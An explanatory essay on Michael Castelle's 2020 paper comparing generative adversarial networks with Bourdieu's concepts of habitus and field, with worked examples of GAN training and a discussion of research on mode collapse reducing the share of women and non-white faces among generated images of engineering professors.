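# Michael Castelle's "The Social Lives of Generative Adversarial Networks" (2020)

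## What Castelle published and what it compares

"The Social Lives of Generative Adversarial Networks" is a January 2020 conference paper by Michael Castelle, who studies computing and society at the University of Warwick. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a pair of neural networks trained together. The generator produces artificial examples, such as pictures of faces, and the discriminator estimates whether an example is real. The paper connects GANs with game theory and the work of Pierre Bourdieu (1930–2002), the French sociologist who studied how people acquire their tastes, manners and sense of where they belong.

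The comparison raises the question of whether two networks that learn by responding to each other are learning socially. In a minimal sense they are, because each network's training depends on the other's output. Bourdieu had more in mind. On his account, people learn from those around them the divisions of a whole society, between classes, sexes and generations, and then use those divisions to judge and act. Whether anything like that happens between two networks is much harder to settle.

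### The publication record

Castelle has a bachelor's degree in computer science from Brown University, did graduate work in sociology at the University of Chicago, and has worked as a software developer.

On a staff page at Warwick, Castelle lists a September 2018 essay, "Social Theory for Generative Networks (and Vice Versa)". The title suggests that sociology may help to explain the networks and that the networks may help to explain something in sociology. A second essay from the same month, "Deep Learning as an Epistemic Ensemble", is named for the wider family of techniques that includes GANs. Castelle lists the 2020 paper as an extended abstract, with a link to a preprint of the full version.

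"The Social Lives of Generative Adversarial Networks" appeared at FAT*, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, which met in Barcelona from 27 to 30 January 2020 and was later renamed FAccT. The conference programme (ACM FAccT, 2020) lists Castelle as speaking on the Wednesday, in a session called "Cognition and Education". The paper occupies only page 413 of the proceedings, according to dblp's contents list for FAT* 2020.

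Castelle's paper takes up one page in the proceedings, but the conference's rules suggest that he submitted a longer version. The ACM FAT* call for papers required submissions of eight to ten pages, roughly 8,000 words. Accepted "archival" papers would appear in full, while "non-archival" papers would appear only as abstracts so that authors could still send the full text to a journal. Reviewers applied the same standard to both and did not know which kind they were reading. Castelle probably chose the non-archival option, since seven other papers from the research sessions also take up one page each and a full version of his paper exists as a preprint. If so, reviewers read the full argument, and the proceedings contain only a small part of it.

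"The Social Lives of Generative Adversarial Networks" (2020) discusses how GANs relate to game theory and to Bourdieu. Valderrama Barragán (2022) refers readers to it on both subjects in *This person does not exist*, an essay on artificial faces. Game theory was part of the technique from the start, but Bourdieu's work was not. To see what Bourdieu might add, readers need a fairly exact idea of what a GAN's two networks do.

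### What the two networks do

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed GANs in 2014. A GAN's generator turns random numbers into an example, such as a picture of a face, and different numbers produce a different face. The discriminator scores pictures from both the training data and the generator, giving a score close to 1 for "real" and close to 0 for "fake". Training adjusts the discriminator to score both kinds of picture correctly, and adjusts the generator to produce fakes that the discriminator scores highly.

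In a hypothetical training run, the generator starts by producing grey smears, which the discriminator can tell from photographs by colour alone. Training then adjusts the generator towards whatever would have scored better, so the smears take on the colours of skin and colour stops being a useful clue. The discriminator then needs another clue, perhaps the position of the eyes. *Examining Pathological Bias in a Generative Adversarial Network Discriminator* (2024) describes the discriminator as learning from the real data together with samples from the generator in its current state. The discriminator's task therefore changes whenever the generator improves.

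Only the discriminator receives real photographs. The generator learns solely through its interaction with the discriminator, a point that the overview *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) treats as crucial. Popular accounts sometimes get this wrong. A 2019 news article that Valderrama Barragán quotes describes the generator as "given real images which it tries to recreate". The error would matter a good deal for Castelle's comparison, because a generator that had photographs would be copying them, and one could describe its learning without much reference to the discriminator. In an actual GAN, everything the generator learns about faces comes from the discriminator's assessment of its attempts.

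The discriminator's assessment carries more information than a pass or a fail. Both networks are differentiable, so one can calculate how a small change in a picture would change the score, and training uses this to correct the generator in detail (the first case below covers the mathematics). If the generator ever matched the real data perfectly, the discriminator could not tell real pictures from generated ones, and its best output for every picture would be 0.5, no better than a coin toss.

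"Real" here means only "from the training data", which people have to assemble. For StyleGAN, a face generator that Tero Karras, Samuli Laine and Timo Aila of the chip company NVIDIA described in December 2018, the researchers gathered 70,000 portraits from the photo-sharing site Flickr. They regarded the collection as varied in age, ethnicity and background, but Valderrama Barragán points out that it also inherited Flickr's biases. A discriminator trained on those portraits learns what faces look like among the people who posted to Flickr, and the generator learns this only through the discriminator. Something from the wider society thus enters the exchange between the two networks, which gives the thicker sense of "social" some basis.

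### Habitus and field

Bourdieu uses *habitus* to mean the lasting dispositions, acquired at home and at school, that shape how people perceive, classify and act. In *Distinction* (1979), a study of taste and class in France, Bourdieu writes that the cognitive structures people use in their practical knowledge of the social world are "internalized, 'embodied' social structures". Children absorb the divisions their society already makes, such as those between age groups, as ways of seeing. As adults, they apply these divisions, mostly without reflection, to sort people and things and to behave reasonably towards them. Bourdieu added that people use the same principles differently depending on their position, and thought that one needed statistics to find out how.

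For example, someone who ate in restaurants with white tablecloths as a child sits down, orders, and sends back a bad bottle of wine without thinking about it, while someone who didn't may have studied every rule and still feel watched. Each perceives the room and acts in it from the same set of habits, not by working through a list, so it is hard to tell where perceiving stops and acting starts.

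A *field* is a social arena with its own stakes, in which people compete from unequal positions. Herms and Lehmann (2025), in *Seeing Like a Field?*, an article on using computer vision to study fields, describe a field as the place where agents and their social positions are found. The same restaurant belongs to a field in which a city's ambitious chefs compete for reviews and for one another's respect. A chef who trained in a famous kitchen starts ahead of one who trained in a canteen, and whether a dish counts as bold or incompetent depends partly on who serves it.

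Habitus is a better basis than field for comparing Bourdieu's theory with GANs. A field needs many positions, and the people in it also fight over what should count as winning, whereas a GAN has only two positions, and its designers fix both of them along with the terms of the contest. Training can't change those terms. Habitus is a theory of how a learner acquires a way of classifying and then acts on it, and a GAN contains one network that classifies and another that produces. The fit is still loose, because Bourdieu located both abilities in a single person and a GAN divides them between two networks.

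### Game theory and Bourdieu together

The two bodies of theory in Castelle's paper are not easy to reconcile. Designers of GANs set the networks against each other and look for a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. In game theory, such players have a score to optimise, but their upbringing is not part of the model.

Castelle later criticised agent-based modelling, an older tradition in sociology in which researchers program individuals with simple rules and watch what patterns emerge. He did so in *Is Language Social Action?* (2026), a commentary on simulated societies whose members run on large language models. He traces the tradition's idea of action to microeconomics and game theory, where an individual picks from a small set of options to optimise one value. He objects that this leaves out language, which he takes to be a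 large part of social action.

A GAN doesn't fit neatly on either side of that line. Each network optimises a single value, much like the agents Castelle criticises, but the generator produces an entire picture, one of an enormous number of possible ones, rather than choosing between cooperating and defecting. Castelle similarly contrasts the range of outputs possible for a language model with the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard two-option game. A game-theoretic description of a GAN can therefore be accurate about what drives the training and still leave out most of what the networks have acquired by the end of it, which is what the concept of habitus describes.

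By 2026, at least, Castelle was critical of Bourdieu's treatment of language. In a footnote to the commentary, he grants that Bourdieu appears to attend to language in action, but argues that Bourdieu sidesteps how language depends on signs and their interpretation. This criticism weakens the paper's comparison less, because the comparison is built on networks that make pictures and uses Bourdieu's idea about perception and judgement.

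### The points of likeness

Comparing the descriptions of GANs with Bourdieu's account of habitus shows five similarities. Castelle does not list these himself.

- The discriminator comes to tell real from fake through exposure to examples, without a programmer's list of criteria, and Bourdieu's social agents come to classify through living among people who already do.
- In both cases the division is older than the learner: the sorting of pictures into real and fake precedes the discriminator's training, and the division of people into age groups and classes precedes the child.
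- The generator's pictures take shape under the discriminator's scores, much as a person's conduct takes shape under the approval and disapproval of others.
- What remains afterwards is a changed tendency to respond, held in a network's numerical settings or in a person's habits, with no written record of the lessons that produced it.
- The results of the learning can serve outside the setting that produced them: engineers reuse the internal representations of either network for other tasks, and Bourdieu held that people carry their dispositions from one part of life into another.

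## Case one: two networks that learn from each other

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, put the whole contest between the two networks into one formula:

$$\min_{G}\,\max_{D}\;\Bigl\{\underset{\text{real } x}{\text{mean}}\,\log D(x) \;+\; \underset{\text{random } z}{\text{mean}}\,\log\bigl(1 - D(G(z))\bigr)\Bigr\}$$

Here $x$ is a real example, $z$ is a set of random numbers and $G(z)$ is the fake that the generator makes from them. $D$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that its input is real. The first term averages the logarithm of the discriminator's scores for real examples, and the second averages the logarithm of one minus its scores for fakes. The logarithm of 1 is zero, and the logarithm falls without limit as a probability approaches zero, so a confident mistake by the discriminator lowers the total far more than a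 hesitant one.

Training adjusts the discriminator's settings to raise the total and the generator's settings to lower it. This opposition makes the contest a minimax game. The generator can affect only the second term, because the first contains no fakes.

A round of training begins with a batch of real examples and a batch of fakes. The program calculates a small change to the discriminator's settings that would raise the total, and makes it. After $k$ such steps, it draws fresh random numbers and makes one small change to the generator to lower the total. Goodfellow and colleagues used $k = 1$, which required the least computing. Fully training the discriminator in every round would have taken too much computing, and with a limited set of examples the discriminator would have overfitted, learning quirks specific to those examples.

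The formula works poorly early in training, when the fakes are unconvincing and the discriminator scores them near zero. If a fake scores 0.01, $\log(1 - D)$ changes at a rate of only 0.01 as the discriminator's raw output (the number it converts into a probability) changes, so the generator gets hardly any correction. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested training the generator to raise $\log D$ instead, which changes at a rate of 0.99 for the same fake. Both versions have the same resting point, but in the second the networks no longer try to move the same quantity in opposite directions, so a GAN trained that way is not strictly a zero-sum game.

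### A worked example

For any fixed generator, the best possible discriminator has a simple form:

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{data}(x)}{p_{data}(x) + p_g(x)}$$

where $p_{data}(x)$ is how often $x$ occurs in the real data and $p_g(x)$ is how often the generator produces it. If one mixed equal numbers of real and generated pictures, $D^*(x)$ would be the proportion of real ones among all the pictures that look like $x$.

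Suppose that 80% of the real photographs show faces without glasses and 20% show faces with them, while the generator produces half of each, and that every fake is flawless taken by itself. In a pile of 100 real and 100 generated pictures, 130 show no glasses and 80 of those are real, so the best score $D$ for a face without glasses is 80/130, or about 0.62. For a face with glasses it is 20/70, or about 0.29. The generator's training lowers $\log(1 - D)$, which is about −0.96 for a face without glasses and −0.34 for a face with them. Training therefore pushes the generator towards faces without glasses.

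| Generator's share without glasses | Best score, no glasses | Best score, glasses | Objective | Push on the generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.62 | 0.29 | −1.285 | fewer glasses |
| 60% | 0.57 | 0.33 | −1.338 | fewer glasses |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.50 | −1.386 | none |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.67 | −1.366 | more glasses |
| 100% | 0.44 | 1.00 | −1.237 | more glasses |

The table assumes that the discriminator catches up after every change. If its scores stayed fixed at those in the first row, the generator would do best by never drawing glasses, which would take it below the real proportion. A discriminator that then caught up would score any face with glasses at 1.00, and the generator would do better by drawing glasses again.

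At 80% the scores are equal and the push disappears. The objective there is −log 4, about −1.386, and Goodfellow and colleagues proved that it reaches this minimum only when the generator's distribution matches the real one exactly. The designers of a GAN want the generator to win in this way, although it is the worst result an optimal discriminator can get. A discriminator that told every picture apart with certainty would score zero, the highest possible value.

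The proof that training converges assumes that the networks have unlimited capacity and that the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that real networks lack this guarantee, and relied on how well they worked in practice.

### What could make the exchange social

No single face in the example looked wrong. The generator's error was in the proportions across its faces, which can be seen only by comparing them with many other people's photographs. The generator corrected the error using scores from the discriminator, which changed whenever the generator did. This is a modest argument for calling the training social. Valderrama Barragán goes further and suggests treating GAN images as "a practical accomplishment of social interactions between generative and discriminative agents".

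The word "agents" is doubtful there, because it suggests two parties who exist before they interact. Castelle's 2026 commentary points to a way around this by citing the sociologist Andrew Abbott, who starts with acts and treats agents as by-products of repeated action. Castelle suggests the idea for simulated people built on language models, but it also suits a GAN rather well. Both networks begin with random settings. Neither can judge or draw a face before the exchange starts, and each acquires its ability by responding to the other. Game theory instead starts with players who already have a list of possible moves and a value for every outcome.

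The pace of learning further supports the social description. Goodfellow and colleagues warned that the two networks had to stay in step, because a generator that trains for too long against an unchanged discriminator produces less varied output. Training the discriminator too far also does harm. In *Wasserstein GAN*, Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017) trained a discriminator to completion on two simple bell-shaped distributions. It soon learned to separate them and then gave no usable correction. A discriminator, like a brilliant teacher, can thus be too good to learn from, and how much the generator learns depends on how far ahead the discriminator is.

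Formal analysis identifies the equilibrium but leaves out most of what happens during training. Arjovsky and colleagues used the discriminator's results to estimate the distance between real and generated pictures, and plotted that estimate over the course of ordinary GAN training. It often stayed close to its maximum while the pictures visibly improved, so it did not reflect the generator's progress.

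### Fixed rules and contested rules

In an interview with Bauman (2025), *Ian Goodfellow on Inventing GANs*, Goodfellow describes a GAN as a game "in the formal game-theoretic sense". Such a game has set moves and payoffs. Bourdieu used the word more loosely. The sociologist Craig Calhoun, writing about Bourdieu, explains that learning a game's rules is not enough to understand it. Players also need a sense of how to play, which includes constant attention to their opponents and good timing. A good basketball player, for example, knows when to shoot as well as how.

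A GAN has some of this. Nobody gives the generator a rule for drawing a face, and its training responds to an opponent at every step. But engineers control the timing by deciding how many steps each network takes and how large the steps are.

The more serious difference is that people in a field can fight over its stakes, and networks cannot. In *A Dialogue on the Ideas of “World” and “Field”*, Howard Becker, an American sociologist who studied jazz musicians and artists, and Alain Pessin, a French sociologist of art, discuss an example from Bourdieu's memoir. As Becker summarises the memoir, French academics in the late 1950s treated philosophy as the important discipline and did not take sociology seriously. The people in control judged newcomers by their accents, clothes and friends as well as their work. An ambitious young sociologist could try to impress the philosophers or attack the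 ranking that put philosophy on top.

A generator cannot change what counts as a good picture. If it began to produce faces with both eyes on one side of the nose, the formula would count them as errors however much people liked them. Goodfellow makes nearly the same point to Bauman when he says that the designers of a GAN explicitly do not want Picasso, because Picasso's pictures fall outside the distribution. Picasso is a standard example of a painter who changed what counted as a good picture.

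Researchers do contest the rules of GANs. Goodfellow recalls staying up all night to finish the 2014 paper and telling his girlfriend that it would be bigger than Maxout, an earlier paper of his that had been the most cited at a leading conference the year before. Three years later, Arjovsky and colleagues argued that the 2014 formula measured the wrong thing and proposed another. Bourdieu's idea of a field fits the researchers much better than it fits their networks, because the researchers have unequal reputations, compete for each other's scarce attention, and disagree about what success means.

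Becker's complaint about Bourdieu makes the comparison even more awkward. In *The Outside Game*, a *New Yorker* profile by Gopnik (2015), Becker says he had always imagined a field as "a zero-sum game being played in a box", full of forces but without any people doing anything. In the conversation with Pessin, he also says that the people in it are caricatures, like the economists' rational man, with only the abilities the theory requires.

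A GAN in its original form really is a zero-sum game in a box with no people in it. If Becker is right, a GAN closely resembles a field because Bourdieu's theory leaves out what a GAN lacks, and the resemblance teaches us little about society. A defender of Bourdieu can answer that Becker overlooks how people in a field also fight over what the stakes are, which a game with fixed payoffs doesn't allow. This reading seems fairer, and Becker wasn't neutral, since he also told Gopnik that Bourdieu was power-hungry and obsessed with career. But this defence also makes Bourdieu's field less like a GAN.

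### Objections from the mechanics of training

Becker was not writing about neural networks. The other objections below are inferences from how GANs work, not arguments from a published critic.

Only the discriminator sees the real photographs, so one could call it a relay between them and the generator. In the ideal case, every successful run on the same photographs ends with the same distribution, so the result shows no trace of the exchange between the two networks. Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that this indirect route may have a statistical advantage, because the generator cannot copy parts of the training pictures directly into its parameters.

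The best reply is that children also learn most of what they know about social class second-hand. They notice which clothes get compliments and which get disapproving looks, rather than surveying how people like them dress. As for the missing trace, the identical ending depends on unlimited capacity. Real networks stop before reaching it, and where they stop can depend on how training went. This reply works for the generator but is weaker for the discriminator, which has its own source and learns from the generator only what the current fakes look like.

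A GAN also has only two players, while a field has many positions. One can meet this objection by replacing the field with Becker's rival idea of a "world", in which people do something together, each watching how others respond and adjusting the next step to fit. Two participants are enough, and they may be fighting the whole time. The back-and-forth of GAN training looks a good deal like that, although Becker specifies that the people involved consciously take account of one another.

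Becker's idea also includes participants whom the comparison with Bourdieu leaves out. He counts everyone who contributes to a work as part of its world, and took the credits of a Hollywood film as his model. The credits for the first GAN would include Frédéric Bastien, a laboratory employee who rushed to finish a feature of the software library Theano so that Goodfellow and colleagues could complete their paper. The credits for a later face generator would include thousands of people who posted portraits to Flickr. A GAN is clearly social in this sense, but so is a spreadsheet program. The claim that two networks learn socially therefore has to mean something more specific.

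Another difficulty is that engineers generally keep the generator and discard the discriminator once training ends, which seems unlike a social relationship. Goodfellow and colleagues did suggest a further use for the discriminator, since the features it had learned could improve other classifiers when labelled examples were scarce. But losing the discriminator does not harm the comparison with habitus, which concerns what lasts after the lessons are over, just as a pupil keeps the accent of a teacher who has died.

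A more serious problem for the comparison with social learning is that the generator stops learning when training ends, so the comparison holds only until then. Castelle lists the inability to update with every interaction as one of the mismatches between language models and people, and a trained generator has the same limitation. Someone who grew up eating in canteens and now eats in restaurants with white tablecloths keeps adjusting for years, however awkwardly, whereas the generator can produce a million more faces without changing.

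### Counterfeiters, artists and critics

GANs were described in social terms from the beginning. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police trying to detect their fake currency. The analogy conveys the rivalry well, but a generator, unlike a real counterfeiter, has no original to copy. Speaking to Bauman in 2025, Goodfellow used an artist and an art critic instead, but had to add that this critic judges only realism, not style.

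Goodfellow also calls the discriminator an art critic when telling Bauman how the invention came about, but the idea arose from a practical problem with pixel statistics. At a going-away party in Montreal in May 2014, fellow students asked for help with a program that would check generated pictures against average brightness, then correlations between pairs of pixels, then products of triplets. There were far too many triplets to fit in a graphics card's memory. Goodfellow suggested that a second neural network could learn perhaps a thousand features worth checking, and the students objected that training one network was hard enough. Goodfellow went home, adapted code from an earlier paper and had a program generating recognisable handwritten digits that night. Goodfellow was recalling these events eleven years later, but the account gives the discriminator a mathematical origin, as a substitute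 for more measurements than the program could handle.

Castelle's commentary gives a good example of how a theory about people can shape software. Will Wright drew on the psychologist Abraham Maslow's theory of human needs when he designed the computer game *The Sims*. He gave each character numerical levels of hunger, comfort and hygiene that fall over time, and the characters act to restore them. Maslow's theory probably affected how the game works, whereas the equations in the 2014 paper don't depend on its analogy of police and counterfeiters.

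The Wasserstein GAN of 2017 gave the second network a more human name, the "critic", although its task had become less like a person's. To better measure the distance between real and generated data, Arjovsky and colleagues used the earth-mover distance, which is the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other, as though both were heaps of soil. In their simplest example, one of two parallel lines slides towards the other, and the earth-mover distance shrinks steadily to zero. The measure behind the 2014 formula stays at its maximum until the lines coincide, then drops to zero, so it doesn't show which direction would bring them closer.

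Arjovsky and colleagues estimated the new distance by training a network they called a critic. It can output any number, whereas a discriminator outputs a probability. The critic is trained to score real examples as far above fakes as possible on average, within a limit on how sharply scores may differ between similar pictures. *How Generative Adversarial Networks and Their Variants Work* (2017) explains that the network is called a critic because it scores its inputs and does not explicitly classify them.

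Suppose the two kinds of face in the glasses example lie one unit apart. The best critic then scores bare faces one point higher than faces with glasses. The average score is 0.8 for the real photographs and 0.5 for the generated ones, and the difference of 0.3 is the share of generated faces that would have to change to match the real ones. Goodfellow's art critic, by contrast, estimates whether each picture is real, which the 2017 critic does not do.

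The new design also weakens the argument from pace. Engineers can train the critic as far as they like, because the earth-mover distance gives a usable correction however far apart the distributions are. Arjovsky and colleagues gave it five training steps for each one the generator took. A fully trained critic, they wrote, "simply provides a loss to the generator", meaning a number to reduce, as in any other network's training. They no longer had to keep the two networks in balance. When they removed a stabilising component from the generator in a test on bedroom pictures, the Wasserstein version still produced samples, but the standard GAN failed to learn.

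So the 2014 game looked most like teaching in its dependence on a well-matched partner, and that dependence was a fault engineers could largely fix. The critic still has to learn, and its scores still change as the generator improves, but it works more like a measuring instrument that needs frequent recalibration than like an opponent.

Goodfellow instead sees a likeness to human learning in some later image generators, which learn partly from people who rate the results. He told Bauman that this was "pretty similar to how a human artist learns from an art teacher". In an ordinary GAN, nobody rates the results, and people contribute to the training only through the pictures they chose to take and share.

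## Case two: how training passes on social inequality

The French school system was Bourdieu's main example of how a society passes on its inequalities. He and the sociologist Jean-Claude Passeron wrote two books about it, *The Inheritors* (1964) and *Reproduction in Education, Society and Culture* (1970). State schools were free by then, and candidates for a national examination sat the same papers. Yet Bourdieu and Passeron calculated in *The Inheritors* that a senior manager's son was forty times as likely to enter university as a manual worker's son, and eighty times as likely as a farm labourer's.

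Money accounts for some of that gap, but Bourdieu and Passeron put more weight on what children learn at home. A lawyer's child hears language like the teachers' at dinner and has visited museums before having to write an essay about painting. A miner's child first encounters that language and art in class, where lessons assume that students already know them. Teachers then mark both children by the same standard, which includes an ease of manner that the school doesn't teach. The lawyer's child therefore gets better marks because of an advantage of birth, but the marks seem to reflect talent.

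In *Loops, ladders and links*, an article on social and machine learning, Fourcade and Johns (2020) point to the distinction Bourdieu made here between "early, imperceptible learning" in the family and methodical learning in school. People don't remember the first kind as a series of lessons, which is partly why its results are mistaken for natural talent.

Some pupils also exclude themselves. A child who knows nobody with a degree may decide that university is not for people like him and leave school before any examiner can reject him. Bourdieu and Passeron called this self-elimination, and it makes the low odds partly self-fulfilling.

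Later, in *The State Nobility* (1989), Bourdieu examined the records that a philosophy teacher in Paris had kept on girls preparing for the most selective colleges. Among girls with similar marks, the comments grew kinder as the parents' social standing rose. The teacher tended to describe the work of girls from modest homes as clumsy or merely diligent, and that of girls from privileged homes as cultivated or subtle. These were all academic terms, and the teacher may never have thought about class while writing them. Bourdieu compared this system to a machine that takes in social rankings and puts out academic ones.

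### Why Bourdieu called habitus generative

Bourdieu held that habitus produces new behaviour in a recognisable style, rather than only repeating remembered behaviour, so it can guide a person in unfamiliar situations. His example in *Distinction* is handwriting. Someone who normally writes with a pen can write on a blackboard in chalk, in letters ten times the size, and anyone who knows their handwriting will recognise it.

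Bourdieu took the word "generative" from the linguist Noam Chomsky, for whom a grammar is a set of rules that lets a speaker form endless new sentences. Chomsky thought the basis of grammar was innate, whereas Bourdieu thought people acquired habitus from their circumstances. In machine learning, a generative model learns to produce examples like those in its data. This use of the word has a separate history from Bourdieu's, but the two are similar enough to make the comparison tempting.

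### The generator as habitus

One can draw a parallel between habitus and a trained generator from Bourdieu's books and the mechanics of training. First, both produce new outputs within learned limits. A face generator can draw any number of people who don't exist, but it will not draw a teapot, and its faces keep to the poses and lighting of its training photographs. Offert's *Latent Deep Space*, an article on scientific uses of GANs, describes the range of pictures a GAN can produce as fixed in advance by both technique and history. Bourdieu similarly wrote in *The Logic of Practice* (1980) that the products of habitus are as far from unpredictable novelty as from mechanical repetition.

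A diner who sends back a bad bottle is responding to the wine, the waiter and the room, whereas the face generator starts from random numbers that have no meaning before training.

Habitus also combines perception and production. In a passage that Fourcade and Johns quote, Bourdieu writes that it "generates meaningful practices and meaning-giving perceptions". A GAN divides perception and production between the discriminator and the generator, but the generator's output still reflects what the discriminator has learned about how faces look.

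The remaining likeness is that a trained generator keeps no record of the corrections that formed it. In *Outline of a Theory of Practice* (1972), Bourdieu used the phrase "genesis amnesia" for the similar way people forget how their dispositions, and the social order that formed them, came about. As a result, what they learned seems natural. In an interview that Fourcade and Johns cite, he told the sociologist Loïc Wacquant that a habitus in the world that produced it is like a fish in water, which "does not feel the weight of the water".

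The word "amnesia" describes the people who use a generator better than it describes the generator, which has no beliefs about where its faces come from. Someone who looks at a page of generated professors may conclude that this is what professors look like. This mistake matters in Bourdieu's theory because people seldom challenge a social order they think is natural.

The missing history also makes it harder in practice to check a generator for bias. Suppose 95% of the faces it generates have light skin. The training photographs may have had the same proportion, or they may have been far more varied. An auditor can't tell which from the finished generator alone, and so needs the training data as well.

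### Reproducing an imbalance and making it worse

In the glasses example from the first case, 80% of the real photographs show bare faces and 20% show faces with glasses. A perfect generator reproduces this imbalance because the training formula rewards matching the data, whatever the data contain.

Suppose the generator suffers mode collapse, a training failure in which it produces only part of the variety in its data. If it draws only bare faces, the proportions become 100 and 0, which is more unbalanced than the data. The objective, which the generator is trained to lower, is then about −1.237 instead of −1.386. By that measure, leaving out glasses altogether is worse than putting them on half the faces (−1.285), although it misses the data's share of glasses by 20 points rather than 30.

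A collapse is therefore a failure by the GAN's own standard. Training doesn't correct it, even though the best discriminator would favour faces with glasses, because training can't directly adjust the share of faces that have them. It can only adjust the generator by working out which small changes to the faces it draws would raise their scores. If no face has glasses, and a faint smudge around the eyes scores worse than clear skin, no series of small improvements leads to glasses.

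Jain, Olmo and colleagues (2020), in *Imperfect ImaGANation*, give a related explanation: the random numbers that would produce a rare kind of face may have little or no chance of coming up, so the generator hardly ever produces one during training. They add that the formula does not penalise the generator for the omission, since the faces it does produce look real. That is slightly too strong. The omission does change the formula's value, as the figure of −1.237 shows, but the generator may get no usable correction from it.

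### The engineering professors

Jain and colleagues suspected that a collapsing generator would lose whichever groups were already scarce in its data. They tested this on the faces of American engineering professors in January 2020, the month of Castelle's conference talk. They collected 17,245 headshots from the staff pages of 47 universities in a national ranking of engineering schools. A program cropped each headshot to the face and shrank it to 64 by 64 pixels. The cropping prevented the generator from fooling the discriminator with a studio background.

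The model was a DCGAN, a 2015 design for images that many practitioners used without modification. Jain and colleagues chose it partly because it used the original training formula and earlier work had shown it to be prone to collapse. They trained it three times from different random starting points, then sampled 50 faces from each generator and 50 from the real headshots.

Jain and colleagues hired 132 experienced workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to judge the faces. Some workers said whether each face had mostly masculine features, mostly feminine features or neither. Others said whether the skin was white or non-white, or that they could not tell. The researchers included two portraits with obvious answers, of the actors Scarlett Johansson and Idris Elba, to help catch anyone clicking at random, and they threw out 18 people's answers. They classified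 each face by majority vote. For gender, they also ran Microsoft's Azure face-recognition service on a larger sample of 1,000 images, with two further training runs.

| What the judges looked for | Judge | Real headshots | Generated faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feminine features | Human raters | 20% | 6.67% |
| Feminine features | Azure | 16.5% | 11.38% |
| Non-white skin | Human raters | 24% | 1.33% |

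Of the 50 real faces, 12 counted as non-white, compared with only 2 of the 150 generated ones. All three falls were statistically significant. If the sampled shares are right, a discriminator that looked only at skin colour could have scored non-white faces at about 0.95 and white ones at about 0.44, so the photographs contained ample evidence of what the generator was leaving out. This weakens the parallel with habitus, because Bourdieu's account suggests that blind spots in taste and in conduct go together, whereas the discriminator had access to faces that the generator hardly ever produced.

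The size of the effect on gender is less certain. The feminine share fell by two thirds in the human count, but by less than a third in Azure's. The generated faces were not photo-realistic, and the raters agreed less about which of them looked feminine, while their agreement on masculine faces hardly changed. Some of the apparent loss may come from raters reading unclear faces as men's. A similar problem could affect the count for skin colour, which had no machine check, but it would have to be very large to explain a fall from 24% to just over 1%.

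Jain and colleagues also looked at a Snapchat filter that makes faces appear more feminine. They matched the skin in before-and-after pictures to a chart of 66 shades. Of six women of colour, five came out one shade lighter and one did not change. Of six white women, two came out lighter, two darker and two the same. Twelve faces are too few to settle anything. Snapchat had also published neither the filter's design nor its training data, so nobody outside the company could tell from the results alone whether the filter had collapsed or had faithfully learned from skewed photographs.

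*A Study on Generative Adversarial Networks Exacerbating Social Data Bias* (Jain 2020), a master's thesis that extends the paper, includes a further test that comes closer to habitus. Jain built a hypothetical "engineering professor" filter, using a type of GAN that alters an existing picture instead of starting from random numbers. When the filter made celebrities in photographs look like engineers, it reliably made women's features more masculine and lightened the skin of people of colour. The network had learned a way of treating faces and applied it to new people, much as a person's handwriting keeps its style when they switch from pen and paper to a blackboard.

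These results come from small pictures and an old design. Even in 2020, Jain and colleagues did not expect StyleGAN, then the leading face generator, to lose as much variety. They reasoned that StyleGAN combines input images, but this is mistaken, because it can also generate a face from random numbers. Many later image generators use diffusion, a method that learns to remove noise from pictures and needs no discriminator. A percentage measured on a DCGAN does not show how those systems represent women or people with dark skin.

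### Whether the networks' failure resembles the schools'

The experiment's most striking result is the fall in non-white faces, from 24% of the training photographs to 1.33% of the GAN's output, but an exact copy of the original proportions would support the comparison with Bourdieu better. In Bourdieu's account, schools reproduce inequality when they work normally, with honest examiners and the same exam papers for everyone. A GAN that kept the share of non-white faces at 24% would do much the same. The drop was a malfunction, and fixing it would restore the original imbalance, so engineers who wanted a different balance would have to do something else.

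Mode collapse can also occur without a social hierarchy. Jain points out that a GAN receives only pixel values and can exaggerate any skew in its data, including skews in pose, lighting, facial expression or accessories. The professor generator seemed to learn that professors often wear glasses. Jain didn't count this as a harmful bias, because people with perfect eyesight face no special obstacles in academic life. Another experiment used CLEVR, a collection of computer-drawn scenes of simple objects, which have no social class. The generated pictures still differed more from the data when the training set was uneven than when it was balanced.

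This example lacks much of what Bourdieu's explanation of inequality requires. In his account, families differ in what they can pass on, schools reward some inheritances over others, and employers accept the resulting diplomas. Some people gain from this and have reason to defend it. The headshots recorded none of these relations, and Jain and colleagues measured gender and skin colour, not class. A generator also has no body, and Castelle counts the lack of one among the mismatches between language models and human actors. For Bourdieu, much of what reveals a person's class is physical, such as accent, posture and the way someone holds a fork.

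A defender of the comparison can reply that it should include the people around the networks. *Beyond Algorithmic Bias* (2021), a study of Google's image search, applies the idea of habitus to an algorithm in this way. It traces the algorithm's "culture" to its owners, its designers and its training data, whose makers had chosen labels that carried a strong social hierarchy. The relevant field then includes the individuals and institutions that shaped the algorithm, and critics can address those with the power to change it. Fourcade and Johns add a less powerful group, the poorly paid workers who label, rate and remove material for social media companies.

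The reply fits the case of the professors particularly well. Universities had hired these people and put their portraits online, so the photographs showed the outcome of a long selection by schools and employers, a process Bourdieu studied. Jain and colleagues said they did not name the universities because they believed most had similar hiring biases. They had chosen the network themselves, and had chosen engineering faculties as an example of an unbalanced group.

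Hiring can explain why only about a quarter of the real faces counted as non-white, but not why almost none of the generated ones did. Explaining that requires the account of random numbers and missing corrections. People are still responsible for using a generator that fails in this way, particularly if they never compare its output with its training data, but their responsibility does not cause the collapse.

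The technical failure can become a social one, depending on how people use the pictures. Jain and colleagues were worried about data augmentation, in which engineers enlarge a small training set with generated examples. Suppose someone has 1,000 photographs in the 80/20 proportion and adds 1,000 faces from the collapsed generator. The new set has 1,800 faces without glasses and 200 with them, or 90% and 10%. A perfect generator would have kept the proportions at 80% and 20%. If the rare group were dark-skinned people instead of people in glasses, and the larger set were used to train a system that screens job applicants by their faces, the missing faces could affect who gets hired.

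## What later writers did with the comparison

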